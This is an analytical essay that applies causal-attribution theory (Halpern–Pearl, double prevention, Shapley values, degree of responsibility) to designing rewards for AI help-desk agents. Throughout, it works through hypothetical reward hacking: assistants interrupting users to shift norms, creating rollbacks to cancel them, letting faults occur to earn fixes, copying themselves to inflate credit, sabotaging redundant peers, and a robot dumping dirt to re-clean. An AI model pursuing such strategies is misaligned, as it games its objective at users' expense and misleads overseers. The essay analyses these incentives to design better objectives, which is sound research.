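An assistant that does everything right earns no reward. A referee of Halpern and Hitchcock's paper raised the general worry that a typical event whose absence would be atypical could never be a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already treat all the factors equally, and that the concept of actual causation is useful partly because it is selective. Hitchcock and Knobe think this selectivity helps people find the right thing to change, and *Cost and Actual Causation* (Zhou 2017) explains it as a way to keep down the cost of intervening. These are good reasons to overlook normal behaviour when looking for the source of a fault, but poor reasons to overlook it when deciding whether to reward good work.

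Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this result in an example about a hospital, by treating the doctor's assignment as unusual. A patient called Billy is ill, and any of 100 doctors could treat him. They rank the possible worlds as follows:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| Nobody is assigned to Billy and nobody treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him | 2 |
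| One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him | 3 |

If the assigned doctor forgets, the actual world has rank 2. The world in which he treats Billy has rank 1, so his omission is a cause of Billy's illness the next day. A world in which one of the other 99 doctors treats Billy has rank 3, so their omissions are not causes. This answers the objection that everyone who failed to act becomes a cause.

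If the assigned doctor does treat Billy, the actual world has rank 1. The world in which he neglects Billy has rank 2, so the evaluator can't use it. She can use the rank 0 world only if she imagines that the doctor was never assigned. The updated definition allows this. The modified definition doesn't let her hold the assignment at a value it didn't have, so under this ranking the treatment is only part of a cause of Billy's recovery, together with the assignment. Under the modified definition and the same ranking, a help desk assistant that fixed its assigned tickets would receive no reward unless the objective also rewarded parts of causes.

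### Who decides what is normal

The designer can avoid the problem by making "doing nothing" typical for every agent, as in the row that gives 20. But this ordering also excuses an assistant that ignores a user's request for help. To reward fixes and also penalise neglect, she needs either an ordering that changes with the situation, as the hospital's does, or a separate ordering for each purpose.

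This gives whoever writes the ordering a great deal of power. Halpern and Hitchcock point out in their paper on modelling that a modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness world. They think she can still defend or criticise an ordering on rational grounds, by citing norms such as frequency, morality, the law, an institution's policy or the proper functioning of a machine. These norms can conflict. Some readers of the bodyguard story objected that poisoning drinks is typical behaviour for an assassin. If so, the witness world, with its poisoned coffee and no antidote, is more typical than the actual world in both respects, and the antidote counts as a cause.

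Norms based on frequency are especially risky for a reward because the agent can change them. Suppose the ordering treats whatever the assistant does in most of the 70 sessions where users work alone as typical for those sessions. If the assistant always stays silent, silence is typical, and the assistant earns only the 20 points for its fixes. If it interrupts 36 of the 70 users, interruption becomes typical, and its silence in the other 34 sessions now counts as a cause of success. The assistant then earns 20 + 34 = 54 points, while the number of satisfied users falls from 90 to 54.

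The same kind of norm would excuse neglect if the objective also penalised the assistant for causing failures. An assistant that ignored most requests would make ignoring them typical, so no single failure would count against it. Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether someone could similarly escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. They suspected that an unreliable neighbour would be just as blameworthy for the dead flowers, but that people might call her less of a cause, because the homeowner chose her. Beebee, by contrast, thinks that people would still say a notoriously careless drug company caused illness by failing to warn its customers.

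A written policy is harder for the agent to shift, provided that the agent doesn't write it. People must also be able to apply the policy before they know what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock note that "don't cause problems" fails this requirement, because you have to decide whether an agent caused a problem before you can tell whether it broke the rule. "Don't interrupt users unless they do badly because you didn't" has the same problem. "Send no messages while the user is typing, and answer every request within ten minutes" meets the requirement, because it can be checked against a log.

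## Removing obstacles, and creating them in order to remove them

An assistant that cancels a rollback acts, unlike one that stays silent. The cancellation is a but-for cause of the user's satisfaction, yet nothing passes from the assistant to the user. Her software works the same way just before and just after the cancellation, and she may never learn that a rollback was due.

### Dependence without production

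*Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow 2023) retells Hall's best-known example of this structure. Billy is flying to bomb an enemy target. The enemy's radar has spotted him and is about to send a fighter pilot, Newt, to shoot him down, when Newt's plane malfunctions and explodes. Billy destroys the target undisturbed. The target's destruction depends on the malfunction, but intuitively the malfunction didn't cause it.

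Hall argues that counterfactual theories need his three principles of production in order to handle preemption, but that double prevention conflicts with each of them:

- **Locality.** No unbroken series of events in space and time runs from Newt's plane to the target.
- **Intrinsicness.** Only the process itself should matter, but satisfaction depends on the cancellation only if a rollback is due, and the scheduler that decides this plays no part in how the fix works.
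- **Transitivity.** A cause of a cause is a cause. Suppose Suzy drops a branch above a bottle, and Billy runs to catch it but trips, so the bottle breaks. His running caused the trip, and without the trip he would have saved the bottle. If the trip therefore caused the breakage, so did his attempt to prevent it.

He therefore classes double prevention as dependence without production.

An assistant rewarded only for production gets no reward for blocking an attack on the user's account or stopping a faulty update before it installs, so it has no reason to do either. It may prefer to let the update install so that it can be rewarded for sending a fix.

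Schaffer's examples of ordinary causes that work by double prevention, as Skow describes them, include the trigger of a gun as well as the catapult. A part called the sear holds back a spring, and pulling the trigger stops the sear from doing so. The spring then drives the striker into the cartridge. Muscles work similarly, since calcium stops a protein from preventing the fibres from contracting. Software does too, whenever one process waits for another to release a lock.

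Hall himself gives a reason not to trust intuition too far here. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. The forest's presence in June is one of the fire's causes, and the rain is partly why the forest was still there, even though it sounds absurd to say that the rain caused the fire. Similarly, the fix still in place on Tuesday afternoon helps satisfy the user, and it is there partly because the assistant cancelled that morning's rollback.

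Skow counts only some cases of double prevention as causation. In the cases he accepts, which he calls "interrupting", the obstacle is already holding the main process back when somebody removes it, as the sear holds back the spring. In the cases he rejects, which he calls "blocking", somebody stops the obstacle before it has begun to interfere, as happened to Newt. He argues that the distinction fits most people's judgements, and that Hall's objections from locality and transitivity apply only to blocking. Locality is an objection only to blocking because a sear has to touch the spring to restrain it, whereas Newt could be anywhere when his plane fails.

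This may be a good account of causation, but it is a poor rule for rewards because it rewards the assistant for letting the user get stuck first. If the assistant cancels the rollback in advance, that counts only as blocking it, and the assistant earns nothing. If the assistant waits until the faulty settings have returned and the user is stuck, and then removes the settings, it has interrupted an obstacle and earns its point.

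### How people judge double prevention

Experiments on people's causal judgements matter to a designer who wants "cause" to mean what users mean by it, or who asks human raters to score the assistant. Early results conflicted. According to *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010), most participants in a study by Walsh and Sloman denied that a person who removed a barrier in front of a marble caused a coin to land heads. In a study by Chang, participants gave an average causal rating of more than 6 out of 7 to someone who removed a barrier in front of a train, which then knocked over a house of cards.

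Lombrozo gave 64 people one of two stories. In the one that closely resembles the help desk, Doug orders pens through a new office system. Eunice later presses a button that normally cancels current orders, but Frank has already disabled cancellations, and the pens arrive. Participants rated, from 1 to 6, how appropriate it was to say that each person caused the outcome. Across both stories, the average rating was 5.08 for Doug's role, 4.66 for Frank's and 1.41 for Eunice's. Frank's role was rated significantly lower than Doug's when both people acted by accident, but the two ratings did not differ reliably when both acted deliberately.

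Her explanation is that people who understand an action through its goal care mainly about whether the outcome depended on it, while people who see only a mechanism also look for a physical connection. In some stories in a second experiment, with 239 participants, the characters wanted the outcome but brought it about through a nervous slip. The double preventer's average rating fell from 4.59 to 3.88, while the average for the person who started the process fell only from 4.94 to 4.75. The larger gap came mainly from the story about the pens. *Revisiting Causal Pluralism* challenges her account with two further experiments, on 400 and 450 people, in which intention raised the ratings of both characters.

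People's causal judgments also depend on what they expect of the obstacle. In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025) told 626 people about a bar where Mike knocks a bottle, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter gets in Jack's way. Participants rated their agreement that each man caused the spill on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of the story | Mike knocked the bottle | Peter stopped Jack |
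|---|---|---|
| Jack could reach it; Peter bumped him by accident | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Jack was slow and badly placed; Peter pushed him | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Jack was a skilled juggler; Peter pushed him | 0.69 | 0.60 |

They then tested five new stories on about 2,000 people. In one, a resentful barista gives decaf, without his knowing, to a man who always drinks coffee after lunch, and the man is tired all afternoon. When the thing that would have prevented the outcome was routine, as the coffee was, participants in four of the five stories rated the double preventer as more of a cause than the event that started the process.

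Quillien, O'Neill and Henne, in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, explain such results with a model that has the same equations as the help desk example, but different variable names. On their account, people imagine many alternatives to what happened, and judge an event to be a cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across those alternatives. In the rollback case, suppose an evaluator imagines alternatives in which the fix is always in place, the assistant cancels half the time, and a rollback is independently due with probability p. The correlation between cancellation and satisfaction is then √(p/(2 − p)), which is 0.90 if p is 0.9 but only 0.23 if p is 0.1. Cancelling an expected rollback therefore looks much more like a cause of satisfaction than cancelling a surprising one.

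Timing also affects which person people judge to be the cause. Quillien and colleagues reanalyse a study by Thanawala and Erb in which Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would block it, and Clara unplugs the scanner. Participants favoured Clara as the cause if she acted last, and Anna if Clara acted earlier. Quillien and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to imagine recent events going differently.

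These participants all judged people in short stories, so it is uncertain how they would reward software. But if raters scored the assistant the same way, it would earn more for cancelling a rollback at the last minute than for disabling rollbacks in advance. It would also earn more if rollbacks were common, which gives it a reason to make them common.

### The antidote that brings the poison

In the earlier coffee example, the assassin had decided against poison and the bodyguard's antidote was useless. Halpern takes a variant from Hitchcock in which the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. Perhaps he wants to make the bodyguard look good. Let B = 1 mean that the bodyguard adds the antidote, P = 1 that the assassin adds poison, and V = 1 that the victim survives:

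- P = B
- V = ¬P ∨ B

In fact B = 1, so P = 1 and V = 0 ∨ 1 = 1. If the bodyguard had done nothing, there would have been no poison, and V = 1 ∨ 0 = 1. The victim survives either way, so the antidote fails the but-for test.

Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, however, the evaluator can freeze P at its actual value and set B to 0:

- P = 1, because the evaluator has frozen it (its equation would have given 0)
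- V = ¬1 ∨ 0 = 0

If P is held at its actual value of 1 and B is set to 0, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of his survival. It is also a cause under the original and updated definitions, with P in W at the same value. Their extra conditions are met because the victim survives whenever B is 1, whatever the value of P.

The evaluator used the same manoeuvre in the preemption case, where freezing BF gave the assistant its point. That revealed work that a backup had made redundant, but holding P fixed here hides the fact that the bodyguard brought about the danger. Lee and Bareinboim's productive actual causation avoids this result, because under it the evaluator can't hold P fixed when changing B alone would change P. But for the same reason, the assistant gets no point when a backup stands down.

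If a company paid bodyguards for causing their clients to survive, and judged causation by any of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions, a bodyguard could earn money by provoking an attack that he knew he could stop. He could also add the poison himself, without an assassin's cooperation.

On the help desk, suppose that a colleague has already installed a working fix (F = 1). The assistant schedules a rollback (G = 1) and then cancels it (K = 1):

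- T = G
- R = T ∧ ¬K
- S = F ∧ ¬R

If the evaluator sets K to 0 and leaves G at 1, the rollback runs and the user is dissatisfied. The cancellation is therefore a but-for cause of her satisfaction, and the assistant earns a full point even though its colleague had already satisfied her. Unlike the bodyguard's antidote, this scheme works even under the simplest test, because creating the danger and removing it are separate actions.

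### The robot that dumps its dirt

A textbook example in artificial intelligence is a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each unit of dirt it removes. Once the floor is clean, it can earn more by emptying its bin onto the floor and starting again. Suppose a floor has three units of dirt, which take ten minutes to remove and no time to dump. The table compares two robots over an hour.

| | Cleans once | Dumps and cleans again |
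|---|---|---|
| Dirt removed | 3 units | 18 units |
| Time with a clean floor | 50 minutes | Almost none |
| Floor clean at the end of the hour | Yes | Yes |

The objective "cause dirt to be removed" gives the second robot six times the reward of the first. An outcome objective that rewards every minute in which the floor is clean gives the first robot more reward. One that rewards only a clean floor at the end of the hour gives both robots the same reward, which removes the incentive to dump dirt but doesn't penalise a robot for dumping it.

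These incentives are inferred from the scoring rules, not from observations of trained agents. A particular agent might never discover the strategy, or might find that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### Judging the whole of the agent's conduct

A natural remedy is to apply the but-for test to everything the agent did, instead of to the cancellation alone. On the help desk, with F = 1, the assistant has four options:

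| Scheduled the rollback (G) | Cancelled it (K) | User satisfied (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The designer has to specify that the assistant's conduct is compared with the first row, where the assistant does nothing. The user is satisfied there too, so scheduling and cancelling a rollback earns nothing. Treating the conduct as one variable with four values isn't enough, because it could still be compared with the last row, where the assistant prevents the outcome.

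The comparison also has to cover a long enough period. If the designer scores each day separately, the assistant can schedule a rollback on Monday and cancel it on Tuesday. Doing nothing on Tuesday would have left the user with the old settings, so the assistant earns Tuesday's point for cancelling. Two agents could do the same within a day if one scheduled rollbacks for the other to cancel.

The remedy also fails if the outcome is itself a repair. Without the robot, nobody would have removed any dirt, so its whole conduct is a but-for cause of the removal of all 18 units. Similarly, the bodyguard's antidote isn't a but-for cause of the client's survival, but it is a but-for cause of the poison being neutralised (P ∧ B), which couldn't have happened without poison. The designer therefore has to reward a state, such as a clean floor or a living client, and compare it with the state that would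 have existed had the agent done nothing. This is still a but-for test, so the assistant again earns nothing for solving a problem that a backup would have solved.

Halpern's remedy for the poisoned coffee is to discount abnormal situations. To count the antidote as a cause, the evaluator had to imagine the assassin adding poison without the antidote being there. That contradicts the story, so she can reject the situation, and the antidote is no longer a cause. This remedy doesn't stop an agent that creates the danger in a separate step. To show that cancelling the rollback was a cause, the evaluator compares the actual situation with one where the assistant schedules the rollback and doesn't cancel it. The assistant schedules the rollback in both situations, so the abnormality of scheduling it doesn't make either one less normal than the other. If the designer treats doing nothing as typical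 for the assistant, leaving the rollback alone is the more normal choice, and the assistant still earns its point for cancelling.

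## Dividing credit among redundant causes

Under a yes-or-no verdict, agents with simultaneous fixes get either full credit or none. To give them partial credit, the designer needs a rule that awards fractions of a point.

Three rules for dividing credit are common. Let N be the set of all n agents, and let v(C) be the value of the outcome if only the agents in a coalition C act.

- Leave-one-out credit, or the difference reward, is the outcome's value with the agent minus its value without the agent: v(N) − v(N ∖ {i}).
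- The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the agent.
- The Shapley value is the agent's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join. It is the sum, over every coalition C that excludes i, of |C|! (n − |C| − 1)!/n! × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)].

In the last formula, the bracketed term is what agent i adds to coalition C, and the fraction in front of it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of C join before i.

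When S = A ∨ B, v is 0 if nobody acts and 1 otherwise. If both agents act, leave-one-out credit is 1 − 1 = 0 for each, because the other's fix is enough. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for each, because removing one fix makes the user's satisfaction depend on the other. The Shapley value is also 1/2 for each, because whoever joins first adds 1, the other adds 0, and each agent comes first in one of the two orders.

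If the user needs both fixes (S = A ∧ B), leave-one-out credit and the degree of responsibility both rise to 1 for each agent, so the designer again awards two points for one user. The Shapley value stays at 1/2 because whichever agent joins last now adds the full value. With two agents, the designer therefore can't use it to determine whether either was dispensable.

### Eleven votes to none

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value differ in larger groups. In an example from Halpern, Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. If one voter had switched, Mr B would still have won 10–1, so each voter's leave-one-out credit is 0. A vote for Mr B becomes decisive only after five other voters switch, making the result 6–5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, and the eleven degrees add up to 11/6. The Shapley value is calculated by averaging over every order in which the voters could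 join Mr B's side one at a time, with those yet to join voting for Mr G. A voter is decisive only if she joins sixth, which happens in 1/11 of the orders, so her share is 1/11.

The table gives the credit of each winning voter in three elections, with the losing votes held fixed.

| Result | Leave-one-out | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 7–4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
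| 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close each voter came to being decisive, so it is comparable across elections. The Shapley value divides a single victory among the people who voted for it. Each winning voter's share is larger in the 6–5 election only because the victory is divided among fewer people. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, make the same distinction and warn against comparing their Shapley shares across models. They give each winning voter in the 7–4 election a share of 1/4, but this appears to be a mistake, because seven such shares add up to more than the one point their formula distributes.

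### How the degree depends on the definition of a cause

Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed the degree of responsibility in 2004. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. A cause has degree 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W, across all witnesses, that are set to values they didn't actually have. A but-for cause needs no such changes, so its degree is 1, however many other but-for causes there are.

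In the preemption case, the backup's late fix isn't a cause, so its degree is 0. The assistant's degree depends on what the designer considers normal. If the evaluator may freeze BF at its actual value of 0, she changes nothing besides the assistant's action, and the degree is 1. If a normality ordering rules out that situation because a good fix fails for no reason in it, she has to imagine that the backup sent nothing. This additional change lowers the assistant's degree to 1/2.

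The degree also inherits the mistakes of the definition it is based on. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, the draft that nobody approved is a cause in S = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. The evaluator must make two changes to show this, so the draft earns 1/3 of a point. Under the updated definition, it earns nothing. But in the election that candidate A won 17–2–0, a vote for B is still a cause under the updated definition. Eight other changes make that vote decisive, so its degree is 1/9, only slightly less than the 1/8 for a vote for the winner.

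Under the modified definition, the evaluator can't give other variables non-actual values, so k would always be 0. She needs a different count. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use one that works with any definition:

degree = m/(c + w)

Here c is the number of actions in the cause, m is the number of those actions that belong to the agent, and w is the number of other actions that the evaluator fixes in the witness. An agent in several causes receives the largest value. For two simultaneous fixes, the cause is the pair, so each agent gets 1/2, as before. Each voter in the 11–0 election belongs to a cause of six votes and gets 1/6, also as before. In the preemption case, however, the late backup also gets 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues let the evaluator fix only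 actions, and BF records an effect, so she can't use BF to distinguish the two agents.

Halpern himself calls the degree of responsibility naive. Suppose one voter controls a block of 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. If blocks can't be split, the voter with 3 votes isn't a cause. If they can, her degree of responsibility is 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if she controlled one vote and the other voter controlled a thousand. Halpern mentions several alternatives, such as replacing 1/(k + 1) with 1/2ᵏ, or giving the voter with 3 votes a degree of 3/8 because three of the eight possible changes to the other block make her decisive.

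An agent may not know k when it decides what to do, because it can't tell what its colleagues will do. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believes. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and nobody knows which one has the only live bullet, that marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. An assistant that expects the backup to send a simultaneous fix half the time can expect ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4 of a point for its own fix.

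### An agent that belongs to many causes

Suppose an expert agent sends a complete fix (E), while two junior agents each send half of another fix (H₁ and H₂). All three contributions arrive at once, and the equation is S = E ∨ (H₁ ∧ H₂). Each agent becomes decisive after one change to another agent's action, so all three have degree 1/2. This seems unfair to the expert, who could have satisfied the user alone, whereas each junior needed the other.

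The degree doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the smallest set of changes. The user would have been dissatisfied without the expert and the first junior, or without the expert and the second. The expert belongs to both of these pairs and each junior to only one. Baier and colleagues make this criticism with a coin game that has the same structure. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025), which assigns responsibility to the states of a computer system, gives a more extreme case, in which a rule based on the smallest set ranks a state that matters in one combination of size 3 above a state that matters in hundreds of size 4. Ordinary judgement may support the critics. Halpern cites one experiment in which people assigned responsibility roughly in line with the degree, and a later one in which they also considered how many ways an event could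 become decisive.

Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value instead. They ask which coalitions could have prevented the outcome, given what everyone else did, and average each agent's contribution to that power over every order in which the agents could join a coalition. The expert gets 2/3 and each junior 1/6. Asking which coalitions could have produced the outcome gives the same shares, because it is equivalent to reversing each order.

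They also offer a version that accounts for what agents knew. Three people are hurt in an accident, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first and third help, the second and fourth don't, and one victim dies. The fourth bystander bears all the responsibility in this version, because only she could be certain her help would save the last victim. A help desk that penalises neglect might prefer this to a rule that blames every agent who could have taken the ticket.

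Triantafyllou and colleagues keep the fraction m/(c + w) but average it over all the causes and witnesses, with weights the designer chooses. If each distinct cause has the same weight, the expert gets 1/2 and each junior 1/4. They tried four weightings on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. In one five-round draw, they found 19 cause-witness pairs, and the larger share of responsibility moved from one team member to the other as the weighting took in more detail. The designer's choice of weighting therefore influences who looks mainly responsible, and nothing in the game determines which weighting is correct.

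Their second change addresses how agents can manipulate their degree of responsibility. In one example, an assassin poisons a victim's water, but would have done it later if he hadn't done it then. The evaluator has to hold the later attempt at "no poison" to show that the first was a cause, so the assassin's degree is 1/2. An assassin with no such backup plan has degree 1, so a wrongdoer can reduce his responsibility by resolving to try again. When the outcome is good, the same rule penalises persistence, since an assistant that would have retried a fix gets half as much credit as one that would have given up. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by leaving an agent's own actions out of w, which gives both agents degree 1.

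### The Shapley axioms

The Shapley value's main attraction is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, give these conditions, which have simple meanings on a help desk:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the outcome, so one satisfied user costs one point. Leave-one-out credit and the degree of responsibility both violate this.
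- Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Nullity: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. This excludes the agent that attaches a friendly note to the assistant's fix, even though the note can count as a cause under the updated definition.
- Additivity: an agent's credit for two tickets together is the sum of its credits for each, so the desk can score tickets one at a time.

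These conditions specify how to divide the values v(C), but not how to calculate them or who counts as a separate agent, and mistakes are possible in both.

### Late backups and extra copies

In the preemption case too, either agent alone would satisfy the user, so the Shapley value again gives each of them 1/2, even though the backup's fix did nothing. A backup that stood by and never sent anything would also get 1/2, if v(C) describes what the agents in C would have done without the others. Likewise, Billy, whose rock arrives late in the rock-throwing example, has degree of responsibility 0 but a Shapley share of 1/2, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021).

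Baier, Funke and Majumdar defend this verdict. They argue that Suzy and Billy did the same thing with the same information, and that we would hold two assassins equally responsible whichever bullet arrived first. They also object to holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, because nobody decided it. Equal division is a reasonable way to assign blame for attempted harm, but it is less suitable for an objective that rewards results, since the user got nothing from the late fix. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating v(C) from the fixes that took effect. Then v is 1 for the assistant alone and 0 for the backup alone, and the assistant gets all the credit. But she needs the variables AF and BF to do this, so she still has to determine who solved the problem even if she uses the Shapley value.

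The other failure is that an agent can increase its share by copying itself. Suppose the assistant and another agent send simultaneous fixes and each gets 1/2. If the assistant then runs a copy of itself that sends the same fix, each of the three interchangeable agents gets 1/3. The assistant and its copy together get 2/3, and the user is no better off. With m identical instances of the assistant, their joint share is m/(m + 1). The degree of responsibility has the same flaw, and a verdict that gives every cause full credit would give the assistant m points.

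The assistant can lose credit by copying itself. If the user needs both the assistant's fix and a colleague's, an extra copy makes the assistant easier to replace, and the combined share of the assistant and its copy falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The assistant would get more credit by splitting its work into two necessary parts, each done by a separate agent, because it would then control two of three equal shares. The designer can remove both incentives by treating all agents under the same control as one, if she knows who controls them. Even then, when two agents' work is redundant, each would receive the full point if the other were missing, which gives it a motive for sabotage.

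### Fixes that work only sometimes

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to agents whose actions have uncertain effects. It defines v(C), the value of a coalition C, as the probability of the outcome if the agents in C keep to their strategies and all the others do their best to prevent it.

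In their example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second would have failed with probability 0.6. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The shares are:

- First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

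The first car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. The total is 0.88 rather than 1 because nobody could have removed the remaining risk of 0.12.

Mu and Najib designed this rule for outcomes that agents should avoid. Applied unchanged to user satisfaction, it would compare the agents' conduct with deliberate attempts to frustrate the user, and reward them for not making such attempts. For a desirable outcome, Mu and Najib suggest that the other agents could try to bring it about instead. The total to divide would then be the actual probability of the outcome minus the highest achievable probability. This is never positive, so the rule could penalize agents for falling short but not reward them for success.

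To give positive credit, the designer can use doing nothing as the baseline. Suppose the assistant's fix works with probability 0.8 and the backup's with probability 0.4, independently. Together they satisfy the user with probability 0.88, and the Shapley shares are again 0.64 and 0.24. These shares reward the agents for the chance of success they created. They are the same whether or not this particular user was satisfied, so they don't identify what caused the outcome on this occasion.

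### Credit for using someone else's work

Doron-Arad and Mossel ask whether fair credit also encourages good work. A "creator" has several options for obtaining the same result. Each relies on different people, and the options may differ in value to the community. A credit rule is incentive compatible if, whenever the creator can contribute to at least one of the most valuable options, every option that earns her the most credit is among the most valuable.

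They prove that no rule can be incentive compatible and also satisfy efficiency, nullity and submodularity, a weaker form of additivity under which overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit. They first show that efficiency and submodularity together force credit to depend only on the option the creator actually chose, then give a simple example where such a rule fails. On the help desk, suppose the assistant can write a clumsy fix worth 0.1 or use a colleague's finished fix worth 1. Each fix is entirely the work of the agent that wrote it, so the assistant gets 0.1 for its own fix and nothing for the colleague's. It therefore gives the user the worse fix, and would do so even if its own were worth almost nothing.

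The example assumes that the assistant contributes nothing by choosing and installing the better fix. If the colleague's fix is useless until the assistant installs it, both the colleague and the assistant are necessary, and the Shapley value gives each 1/2. The assistant then prefers the colleague's fix to its own fix worth 0.1. But if its own fix were worth 0.6, it would still choose its own, worse fix, so crediting the assistant for installation reduces the problem without removing it.

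Incentive compatibility is possible without submodularity. For example, Doron-Arad and Mossel describe a rule that divides the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to any of the options. In the original example, the assistant would get 0.05 for its own fix and 0.5 for the colleague's, so it would correctly choose the colleague's. They compare this rule to the way scientists cite earlier work without giving it numerical weights. The drawback for a causal objective is that an agent gets an equal share for work that nobody used, so the late backup would again get credit, and so would any copies.

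### Matching the rule to the purpose

A designer has a strong reason to use leave-one-out credit if she wants to influence what an agent does. If she compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the baseline is the same whichever action the agent chooses, so the agent can increase its credit only by improving the outcome. The assistant in the last example would earn 1 for installing the colleague's fix and 0.6 for using its own. However, credits no longer add up to the value of the outcome. The colleague may also earn 1 for the same user, and two agents with redundant fixes earn nothing. Giving them nothing is acceptable if she wants to discourage duplicated work, but not if she has to pay each agent for what it did.

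The Shapley value is better for dividing a fixed sum, such as the $0.99 that Intercom charges for a resolution, among the agents that worked on a ticket. The designer should calculate it from the fixes that took effect and count agents under common control as one. She might use the degree of responsibility to audit the desk, since she can compare it across tickets and teams. An agent whose degree is 1 on most of its tickets has no backup. Equal division suits a designer who mainly wants agents to reuse each other's work and can tolerate some unearned shares.

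The rules also require different amounts of information. Leave-one-out credit takes one comparison per agent, whereas an exact Shapley calculation for 20 agents involves more than a million coalitions, most of which the desk will never have observed. Exact degrees of responsibility are also impractical to compute for long sequences of actions. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, approximate them by searching selectively through alternative actions. They found that if the evaluator can't reconstruct the chance events behind the outcome, a good approximation may be impossible even with unlimited computing time.

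## Training teams of agents on divided credit

A designer can use divided credit as a training signal, so that each agent learns to repeat what earned it credit. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the best-known version around 2000. Their difference reward is leave-one-out credit, with the missing agent's action replaced by a fixed default, such as doing nothing. This speeds up learning when agents make separate contributions. Suppose ten agents each handle their own ticket and each succeeds half the time. If every agent's reward is the total number of satisfied users, nine tenths of the variance in that reward comes from the other agents' tickets. The difference reward subtracts the results of those tickets, so each agent needs far fewer examples to learn which of its own fixes work. But it still gives nothing to agents whose fixes are redundant.

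### Removing an agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of language models on mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. To calculate the Thinker's credit, the researchers also have the Solver answer the problem alone:

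Thinker's credit = team's score − Solver's score alone

The Thinker earns credit if the Solver needed its help, nothing if the Solver would have been right anyway, and negative credit if it led the Solver into a mistake. The same calculation doesn't work for the Solver, because a team without a Solver gives no answer. The Solver instead learns from a combination of the team's score and the score it gets when working alone.

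The main comparison was with a shared reward, which gives both models the team's score. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a test of 500 problems:

| Model used for both roles | Shared reward | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 |

The gains amount to between 5 and 11 problems. Across all the test sets, counterfactual credit did better in 13 of 18 comparisons, but one loss was large, with Qwen2.5 7B scoring 45.0 instead of 57.5 on a set of competition problems. With a second training algorithm, it did better in 7 of 15 comparisons and worse in 5. It also used more computation. The evidence that it improves training is modest.

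Li and colleagues report that the shared reward remained competitive in several settings, especially where the Solver could already solve many problems alone. In those settings the Thinker is often redundant and its credit is often zero. They see the zero credit as an advantage, since a Thinker that adds nothing no longer earns a reward for the Solver's work.

The paper's own theory suggests that this matters less than it seems. The paper proves that subtracting the Solver's solo score doesn't change the average direction of the Thinker's updates, as long as the solo score doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction is then the same whatever the Thinker writes, so it can't make one piece of reasoning look better than another. A shared reward does reinforce whatever a redundant Thinker happened to write, but it reinforces something different the next time, and these updates cancel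 out on average. The benefit of the subtraction is that it can make learning less noisy, if the solo score is a better reference point than zero. In practice, the training program also rescales the credit, so the rewards with and without the subtraction are only roughly equivalent.

### Replacing a message

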